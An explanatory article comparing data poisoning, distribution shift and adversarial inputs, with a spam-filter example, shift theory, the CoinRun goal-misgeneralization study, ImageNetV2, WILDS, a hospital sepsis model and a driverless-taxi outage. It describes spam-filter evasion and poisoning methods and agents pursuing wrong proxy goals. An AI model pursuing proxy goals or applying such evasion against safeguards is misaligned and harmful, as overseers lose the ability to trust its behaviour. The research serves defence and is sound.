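# Distribution shift and adversarial inputs at deployment, compared with poisoning of training data

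## Training, deployment and the assumption that links them

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers collect data, fit a model to them, test it, and then deploy it, which means putting it to work on new inputs. A deployed model can fail because someone corrupted its training data, which is called poisoning. It can also fail when the training data were sound, either because the inputs it receives in use differ from those data (distribution shift) or because someone built an input to mislead it (an adversarial input). All three problems produce wrong answers after deployment, so an operator who looks only at the errors may struggle to tell them apart. Their remedies differ, however, because of what a good test score does and does not guarantee.

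### Models, loss and risk

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. For a spam filter, $x$ is an email and $f(x)$ is either "spam" or "honest mail". Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, each training example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct answer, and the training algorithm searches for parameters that bring the model's outputs close to those answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the life of a predictive model into this training stage and a deployment stage, in which the model makes predictions on new, unlabelled data. Because these inputs arrive without their correct answers, nobody sees the error rate directly.

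The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the output $f(x)$ is when the correct answer is $y$. The simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a spam filter, someone who would rather see an advertisement than miss a job offer could instead set the loss to 10 for discarding a legitimate message and 1 for letting spam through.

Risk is the average loss over a distribution, meaning a source of inputs and correct answers in which some pairs turn up more often than others. Let $P$ be the training distribution, the source from which the training data are meant to come, and $Q$ the deployment distribution, the source that the model meets in use. Then

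$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over pairs from the distribution named beneath it. With the 0-or-1 loss, $R_P(f)$ is the error rate on the training distribution and $R_Q(f)$ is the error rate in use. The model and the loss are the same in both formulas. Users only ever experience $R_Q$.

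Nobody can compute either number exactly, because nobody holds a whole distribution. Developers hold a sample, and they average the loss over its $n$ examples to get the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The average loss on the training examples tends to understate $R_P(f)$, because training chose the parameters to make that loss small. Developers therefore hold some data out of training as a test set. If the test examples are independent draws from $P$, their average loss estimates $R_P(f)$, with a typical error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. A filter with a true error rate of 1% will usually misclassify between 0.8% and 1.2% of 10,000 test messages.

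### The same-distribution assumption

So a test score is evidence about $R_P$. Using it to predict $R_Q$ requires assuming that $P$ and $Q$ are the same. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines the absence of shift as equality of the joint distributions, $P(X,Y) = Q(X,Y)$, which covers both the mix of inputs and the relation between an input and its correct answer. Textbooks usually make this part of the "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) assumption, which says that every example, past or future, is an independent draw from one unchanging source.

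*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes two ways of violating the assumption. If the training examples depend on one another, the empirical error may approach the expected error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or never. If the new data come from another distribution, the empirical error estimates the wrong quantity, and a larger sample from the old source doesn't fix this. For example, ten million test messages from last year give a very precise estimate of last year's error rate, but this year's may differ.

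Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the premise as a contract that deployment often breaks, and writes the cost as one extra term:

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

The equation is true by construction, because $\Delta$ is just the difference between the two risks (it can even be negative, if live inputs happen to be easier). Its use is in showing where each kind of knowledge applies. Put the test score $\hat R_{\text{test}}$ into it and the risk in use becomes

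$$R_Q(f) = \hat R_{\text{test}}(f) + \big(R_P(f) - \hat R_{\text{test}}(f)\big) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

The bracketed term is sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. Data from $P$ alone put no comparable limit on $\Delta$. Zhao points out that without some assumption connecting $P$ to $Q$, a model can be perfect on everything its developers observed and still behave arbitrarily on the inputs it receives after deployment. Trust in a deployed model therefore always rests partly on an assumption about how $P$ relates to $Q$, which developers cannot check with the test set.

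*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its particular training sample, often only partly explains a drop in performance after launch. In the paper's set-up, the training data mix ordinary and crisis periods in some proportion, and the next period turns into a crisis with some probability. When the proportion of crisis periods differs from that probability, risk in deployment rises by an amount that depends on the size of the mismatch and on how well the models under consideration can tell the two regimes apart. The paper's empirical check uses synthetic data, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how often it matters in practice.

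The assumption that $P$ equals $Q$ justifies using a test score as a forecast, but matching distributions are not always best for learning. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025), a theoretical paper on functions with yes-or-no inputs, shows that a class of functions can be learnable under some training distribution but not when the training distribution matches the test distribution. Developers may have good reasons to train on an unrepresentative mix, but they still need a representative one for the test.

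### Three places where the promise can break

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists several gaps between a finite dataset and good performance in use. The sample may be too small, which is the ordinary sampling error above. The sample may not follow the intended distribution, because of measurement noise or wrong labels. The deployment distribution may also differ from the intended one. The last two gaps can arise without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause the second gap by corrupting the training sample.

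An attacker can also wait until the model is fixed and then choose its input. $R_P(f)$ is a poor guide in this case because it is an average over $P$. It may be tiny because the model makes few mistakes on typical inputs, but the attacker only needs to find and send one input that causes a mistake, however rare that input is under $P$.

Different research communities have tended to study different parts of this problem. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks at both training and deployment, and explicitly leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, treat accidents and crafted threats as two halves of "robustness" but put hidden behaviour planted by an attacker under "monitoring". In his slides *Robust ML*, Mądry lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and brittleness under distribution shift together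 as the failure modes that worry him most, and this grouping suits an operator best.

### A spam filter that fails in each way

Spam filters make a good running example because people have attacked them for as long as they have used them. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, explains the basic design on its blog. A person sorts messages into spam and honest mail, the filter scores each word by how often it occurs in one pile as against the other, and the scores of its words decide where a new message goes. In the version known as naive Bayes, which treats words as if they occurred independently, the scores multiply:

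$$\frac{\Pr(\text{spam}\mid \text{message})}{\Pr(\text{honest}\mid \text{message})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{spam})}{\Pr(\text{honest})} \prod_{w} \frac{\Pr(w\mid\text{spam})}{\Pr(w\mid\text{honest})}.$$

Suppose "prize" occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of honest mail, a ratio of 20 to 1, while "meeting" and "agenda" each occur in 1% of spam and 10% of honest mail, a ratio of 1 to 10. If spam and honest mail are equally common and the other words are neutral, the odds that a message containing "prize" is spam are 20 to 1.

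Real filters of this kind tested very well. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, treated it as a problem that most of them got stuck at 99.9%. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, ran one over 10,075 messages of his own mail. It caught 99.80% of the spam and misfiled 0.06% of the honest messages, or about four out of 6,658. These results come from one man's mail over one period, though. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, point out that the content of spam changes over time, that public collections of honest mail are scarce, and that it is hard to build one that represents different kinds of user.

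The first failure can happen without an attacker. The owner of the mailbox volunteers to run a charity raffle, and honest messages about prizes start to arrive. The filter multiplies by 20, as before, and bins them. Suppose raffle mail makes up a tenth of all messages and the filter gets 30% of it wrong, while its error rate on everything else stays at 0.1%. The risk in use is then $0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 3.09\%$, about thirty times the figure from the test. The training mail was clean and correctly labelled, but it included no messages about the raffle.

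A spammer can make the same filter misclassify spam by padding it with innocent words. Adding "meeting" and "agenda" to the prize message lowers the odds that it is spam to $20 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.2$, or 5 to 1 in favour of honest mail, even though the filter's counts are accurate and its arithmetic is right. But the spammer has to know which words to add. The programmer Paul Graham, whom Graham-Cumming quotes, argued in 2002 that this difficulty would defeat the attack, because the most innocent words (friends' names, terms from one's work) differ for every recipient.

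At the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks that tested this. In the first, he added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, each message also carried a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when someone opens the mail, and he used the words from messages that arrived to train a second Bayesian filter. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam past the first filter. This is an early case of using one learning system to defeat another. Blocking remote images stops the attack, so it isn't much of a threat to a single mailbox, but Wittel and Wu thought it might be worthwhile against a large group of people who share one filter.

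Their own experiment needed no feedback. They padded one short spam message with common English words, making 1,000 variants at each length, and sent them to two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. With 100 added words, SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate mail. CRM114 caught every variant at every length. Graham-Cumming reports a criticism that the test messages had minimal headers, and most such filters rely heavily on headers, so the SpamBayes result may overstate the danger. Still, the gap between the two filters suggests that a high score on ordinary mail is weak evidence of resistance to padding.

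The remaining failure starts in the training mail. Spammers write half of what a spam filter learns from, and Princeton CITP describes such filters as "trained by the bad guys". Suppose a spammer sends out messages full of the words "meeting" and "agenda", users report them, and the share of spam containing each word rises from 1% to 10%. Each word's frequency in spam relative to honest mail then rises from one tenth to 1. An honest message containing "prize", "meeting" and "agenda" used to pass, with odds of 5 to 1 that it was honest. The filter now blocks it, with odds of 20 to 1 that it is spam.

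Reports of how well poisoning a spam filter works vary widely, mostly because the attacks differ. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 test at Dalhousie University in which adding common words to the training and test spam cut a filter's precision (the share of messages marked as spam that are spam) from 84% to 67% in one run and from 94% to 84% in another. In his own attempt, he flooded a self-training filter with one-word spams to dilute its scores, and needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real spams delivered. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. Wrecking a filter seems much easier than getting it to let spam through while it otherwise keeps working.

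Writers of that period often called padding "poisoning" too, as the title of Graham-Cumming's article suggests. Vassilev and colleagues now use the terms more clearly, with poisoning happening at the training stage and evasion altering the inputs of a model already in use. The distinction depends on the stage attacked, not on the attacker's aim. The one-word flood was meant to get spam delivered, as padding was, but it was poisoning because it worked through the training data.

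In the table, "clean training data" means a sample that really does come from $P$, with correct labels.

| Failure | What changed | When | By whom | Would clean training data have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (reported junk full of "meeting") | The training sample | Before or during training, including any retraining | An attacker | Yes, if the attack works only through the data |
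| Distribution shift (raffle mail) | The source of live inputs, so that $Q$ differs from $P$ | Between collecting the training data and using the model | Nobody in particular | No, though training data with raffle mail in them might have |
| Adversarial input (padded spam) | The individual message | After training | An attacker | No |

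## How unseen data distributions make a sound model fail

The spam filter failed on the raffle mail even though nothing was wrong with its training data. To judge how bad such a failure can get, and whether more data or new labels would fix it, an operator needs to know which part of the distribution changed.

### Three types of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

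$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

One can draw a pair by picking an input and then its correct answer, or by picking a class and then an example of it.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so $P(X) \neq Q(X)$, but the correct answer for each input stays the same, so $P(Y\mid X) = Q(Y\mid X)$. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way but calls it "individual selection bias". One of the paper's examples is a classifier that learned to recognize chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognize them in paintings, where they look different but have the same correct labels.

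In label shift, the frequency of the classes changes, $P(Y) \neq Q(Y)$, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $P(X\mid Y) = Q(X\mid Y)$. During a flu epidemic, for example, more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so $P(Y\mid X) \neq Q(Y\mid X)$. For example, when someone who signed up for a newsletter loses interest and starts to report it as junk, the correct label for the same message changes.

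Covariate shift leaves the model's average loss $r(x)$ on each input $x$ fixed but changes how often each input occurs. The risk in use is the average of $r(x)$ under the new input distribution $Q$, $R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[r(X)]$. This would not harm a model that made no mistakes on any input, but real models tend to be weak on inputs that were rare or absent in training, so their risk rises when those inputs become common. Concept shift changes $r(x)$, so even a previously flawless model can start to make mistakes.

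The remedies differ too. Liu and colleagues describe importance reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by how much more likely that example is under the new distribution than under the old one. Under covariate shift the weight is $Q(x)/P(x)$, which a developer can estimate without new labels. But reweighting doesn't help with kinds of input that are missing from the training data, and after a concept shift some of the old labels are wrong.

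The raffle mail fits two of these definitions. A person who reads a whole raffle message would call it honest mail this year or last, so only the mix of messages has changed, which is covariate shift. But for a crude filter whose only input is whether a message contains "prize", the change is concept shift. By the word counts given earlier, 95% of the messages containing "prize" were spam. Once raffle messages, which all contain the word, make up a tenth of the mail, that share falls to 46%, so the most likely answer for the same input has changed. The type of shift therefore depends on what the model's inputs record as well as on what happened in the world. Giving the filter the sender's address might turn the concept shift back into covariate shift, which is easier to handle.

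### What a change in prevalence does

Label shift can ruin the usefulness of a model that is performing exactly as it did in testing. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If a fraction $\pi$ of the population is ill, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\Pr(\text{ill}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

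| Of 10,000 people tested | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |

A clinic that acted on every alarm would go from being wrong one time in three to being wrong more than five times in six. But the overall error rate would fall slightly, from 5.5% to 5.05%, because there are fewer ill people to miss. An operator who watched only the overall rate would think the test had improved slightly.

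Strictly speaking, the relation between input and answer has changed here as well, since a positive result now implies a different probability of illness. People still call this label shift because the detection rate and the false-alarm rate did not change. With those rates fixed, an alarm multiplies the odds of illness by $0.90/0.05 = 18$ at any prevalence, so anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate the probability of illness after an alarm without retraining anything.

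### How much can shift cost?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained on one distribution should do well on another. Their theorem covers yes-or-no classification, with the error rate as the risk. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that a developer is choosing among, for instance all the filters one can make by adjusting word scores. For every model $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

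$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) \;+\; \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) \;+\; \lambda .$$

The source error $R_P(h)$ is what an ordinary test set estimates.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)$ measures how much the two input distributions differ in ways that affect models in $\mathcal{H}$. Any two of these models disagree on some fraction of inputs from $P$ and some fraction of inputs from $Q$. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs of models. It doesn't depend on the correct answers, so unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate it if $\mathcal{H}$ is not too rich. When samples replace the true distributions, the theorem has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. Ben-David and colleagues preferred this divergence to the standard distance between distributions, which in general can't be estimated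 reliably from finite samples and counts differences that may not affect any model in $\mathcal{H}$.

The last term is the combined error of the best joint model:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[ R_P(h') + R_Q(h') \big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint model. On $Q$, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate on $Q$ exceeds the rate on $P$ by at most half the divergence. On $P$, the two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with $\lambda = R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$.

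The bound gives no reassurance when $\lambda$ is large. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct answer flips. The divergence is zero, yet a model that was perfect on $P$ is now always wrong. Every model's error rates on $P$ and $Q$ add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$, and the bound says only that the new error rate is at most 100%. This change can't be predicted from the inputs, and estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from $Q$, which operators usually lack. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter from one group of users to another. They assume that users generally agree about what is spam, which the bound expresses as a small $\lambda$.

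The bound can also be too pessimistic. It accounts for the worst pair of models in $\mathcal{H}$, so a large value doesn't mean that a given model will fail. If $\mathcal{H}$ is rich enough for some pair to agree on nearly all of $P$ and disagree on nearly all of $Q$, the divergence term alone approaches 1 and the bound again permits any error rate. For large neural networks, the bound is therefore more useful for explaining what transfer requires than for predicting whether it will work.

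### Shortcuts

Even when a good joint model exists, training may not find it. Many rules usually fit a finite set of examples about equally well, and some of them are shortcuts that work on the training distribution because of a regularity the deployment distribution lacks.

If a developer combines spam from a 2003 archive with legitimate mail from a colleague's 2005 mailbox, the date in the header separates the two classes perfectly. A filter that reads headers can score 100% on held-out messages from the same pool without learning anything about spam, and then let through all spam sent in 2005. The held-out test can't detect this problem because its messages have the same split in dates.

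In the bound, $\lambda$ is small here because a filter that uses the wording would do well on both distributions. The divergence is large because the date rule and the wording rule nearly always agree on the old mail and often disagree on the new. Unlabelled mail is enough to reveal this disagreement, but not to determine which rule is right.

A model can learn a shortcut even if the shortcut is sometimes wrong. If the date gives the right answer 99% of the time and the wording 95%, a training algorithm that minimizes average loss will tend to rely on the date. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that ease of learning matters. They expect systems to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended rule does, or that give more frequent feedback during training. Training data in which the shortcut and the intended rule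 give different answers helps prevent this.

### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

Langosco and colleagues studied shortcuts in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. They distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. It may lose its skills and get stuck or act senselessly, or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded. They call the second failure goal misgeneralization.

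Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random accessible places. The agent still competently reached the right-hand end but generally ran past the coin, because going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training.

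Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels did much better. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

The reward in this experiment matched exactly what the designers wanted, so it did not cause the failure. The agent's "goal" is inferred from its behaviour, though, and more than one goal can fit. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two components of one agent had learned different proxies.

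In another experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had not established whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test of whether a goal-seeking agent or a simple mechanism is more likely to have produced the observed actions. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for a policy that had memorized a route and got lost. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

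*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that scattering coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a different algorithm pursued the coin correctly after it continued to learn in the changed levels, without any reward information from them. These are small games with one known ambiguity. A developer who doesn't know which two cues coincide in the training data can't add examples that separate them, as scattering the coins did.

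The distinction matters for safety because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, a capable agent with the wrong objective can do more damage than an incompetent one. It is also harder to detect through monitoring than an agent that keeps falling into lava, because it completes every level and appears to work unless somebody checks whether it collected the coins.

### Measured drops: ImageNetV2 and WILDS

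*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose on new data when nobody designs the shift to cause trouble. The team tried to avoid any shift at all. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. The team rebuilt its test set by following the original procedure, using images from the same website and period and paid annotators who worked from the original instructions. They called the resulting 10,000 images ImageNetV2. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

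Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could account for about one point.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were a little harder, owing to details of how annotators had filtered the candidates. Overfitting to the old test set was another plausible cause, since researchers had tuned their models against it for a decade. But overfitting should have hurt the newest models most and let some older ones overtake them. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and models with higher original scores lost slightly less.

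Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in that filtering. The replication had tried to match the original images on selection frequency, the share of annotators who accept an image's label. Estimates from a few annotators are noisy, and an image whose estimate is high by chance is often harder to classify than it seems. After measuring again and correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues attributed all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop to the difference in selection frequency. Most of the drop therefore came from a real shift that the replication's makers had introduced without noticing. For anyone who claims that their test data match their users, this is arguably more worrying than an unexplained weakness in the classifiers.

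Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, went looking for shifts of the kind that practitioners face. They assembled ten datasets, among them animal photographs from 323 cameras, tumour slides from five hospitals, and satellite images from different years and regions. In each, the data come from several domains (a camera, a hospital, a region), and a distribution is a mixture of them:

$$P = \sum_d q_d\, P_d .$$

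Distribution shift can introduce a new domain, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. It can also change the proportions $q_d$, and then even a good average may hide a group on which the model performs poorly. For example, a model that classified land use from satellite images had an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

On all ten datasets, standard training gave substantially lower accuracy out of distribution, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. These results give little evidence of how often shift does harm, however, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets that showed a large drop. They also list candidates they left out because they did not find a large drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and sentiment analysis of product reviews over time, so a change of place or year is not enough to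 predict a failure.

Researchers also warn against relying on artificial tests. A model that copes with digitally added noise may not cope with photographs from a new source, and one method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

The stable ranking on ImageNetV2 suggested that a developer who can't test on the new distribution might still choose the right model by picking the one that performs best on the old distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. For each pair of distributions, they plotted every model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the familiar data, after rescaling both axes with the probit function, which stretches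 the regions near 0% and 100%.

For many pairs, the points fell almost exactly on a line. $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it.

This is strong evidence about how models rank, but a developer can predict a model's accuracy on the new distribution only after measuring the line that relates it to accuracy on the old one. A score of 83% on the original ImageNet test set corresponded to about 72% on ImageNetV2, and a developer could not have worked out from the old test data alone that it wouldn't be 80% or 60%. Measuring the line requires testing at least a few models on labelled data from the new distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a method that uses unlabelled data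 instead, but does not claim that it works universally.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in the WILDS tumour slides, which vary because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A hospital that bought the model with the best test score could therefore have ended up with one that performed at about chance on its own slides. The linear fit was also weak ($R^2$ of 0.536) for wildlife classifiers trained from scratch.

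Later work found cases where the relationship reverses. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, in theory and in experiments, that accuracy on new data can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises when wrong labels are combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input with no bearing on the answer. A flexible model can use these features to memorize mislabelled examples, and this may do no visible harm until the features change. The paper cites earlier studies by Wenzel and colleagues and by Teney and colleagues, which found that the relationship holds in most datasets and configurations but not all.

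The claim can therefore still serve as a default for choosing between models when the shift is mild and the labels are clean. It is a poor basis for a safety case, because the exceptions include medical images and an operator can't tell from familiar data alone whether a new site will be an exception.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a larger and more varied collection of data, complicates things further. In experiments by Miller and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data, but they followed a different line on wildlife photographs. When a model is pretrained on much of the public web, it is hard even to say which data are familiar to it.

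### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how these problems can occur together. This commercial program, built into widely used hospital record software, repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

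The developer had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), a commentary on the study, reports that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct.

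Part of the fall in measured accuracy came from a change in how the model was evaluated, rather than from distribution shift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developer, Epic, had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. A team member said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition.

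The timing also suggests that the model relied on a shortcut. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A later study, reported by the University of Michigan (2024), found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. A model can score well by tracking doctors' suspicions but add little when a warning would be useful.

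*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the sepsis model's performance ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. The first version had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the spread must come from differences in the patients, the hospitals' practices or the way each study measured success.

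In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital system can tune on its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers then set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

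| Health system | Sepsis rate among scored patients | Threshold score | Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Prevalence explains some of the difference in how reliable the alarms are. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own detection and false-alarm rates, about half of its alarms would be right instead of a fifth. But prevalence can't explain why Michigan, with more than twice MetroHealth's sepsis rate, had less reliable alarms. The false-alarm rates differ fourfold, so the patients without sepsis or the locally tuned models must differ between systems, and probably both do. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could therefore get alarms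 that are much more or less reliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every institution validate the model locally, and report that more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

A shift can also break a system whose model handles each input acceptably. On 20 December 2025 (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025), a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses and that many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets, some stopping in front of dark signals and others in the middle of intersections. Waymo suspended its service.

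According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars already treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the outage. Occasionally, though, a car asks for confirmation before it proceeds. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and in some cases cars waited for a response while traffic built up around them. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages.

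If this is right, it was mostly covariate shift, because dark signals went from rare to ubiquitous while their meaning stayed the same. A precaution that causes little delay when cars need it one at a time became a bottleneck when many needed it at once. Testing each crossing separately would not have exposed this, because the crossings weren't independent. The account comes from the company and gives no figures for requests, delays or stranded cars, so outsiders can't judge how much of the trouble came from the backlog and how much from the driving software.

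Waymo's fix was to send the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. A single dark signal and a city-wide blackout can look the same from one intersection, and the update lets the software treat them differently.

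## How adversarial inputs make a model fail, and how they differ from accidental shift

The power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights regardless of how Waymo's software would cope. Someone trying to stop the cars could look for the lights that the software handled worst and tamper with only those. The damage an attacker can do depends on their goal, what they know about the model and how far they can change its inputs.

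### Goals, knowledge and permitted changes

Attackers usually use adversarial inputs to make a model produce a wrong output, though they may also want to disrupt a service or extract private information from it. Sometimes any wrong output will do, and sometimes the attacker needs a specific one. Someone who wants to pass a face-recognition camera without being identified doesn't care whose name comes up, but someone who wants to enter a locked building needs the system to mistake them for a person who is allowed in.

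Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its training data a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings and may only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker knows something in between. Developers test against white-box attackers because a defence that holds against them should also hold against attackers who know less. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that a model gets wrong, and an attacker who can't query the model at all can train a substitute, find inputs that it gets wrong, and try them on the real target.

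The set $S$ of permitted changes contains those that leave the correct answer unchanged. For photographs, researchers usually let each pixel change by up to some small amount $\varepsilon$, so that a person sees the same picture. Other inputs need other rules. Altered malware must still run, and a sticker on a road sign must work from different distances and angles and in different light.

Researchers choose $S$, but real attackers don't have to stay within it or limit themselves to small changes to pixels. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords) that left 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of using mathematical optimization. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me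 found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

Once $S$ is fixed, though, the risk under attack has an exact definition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

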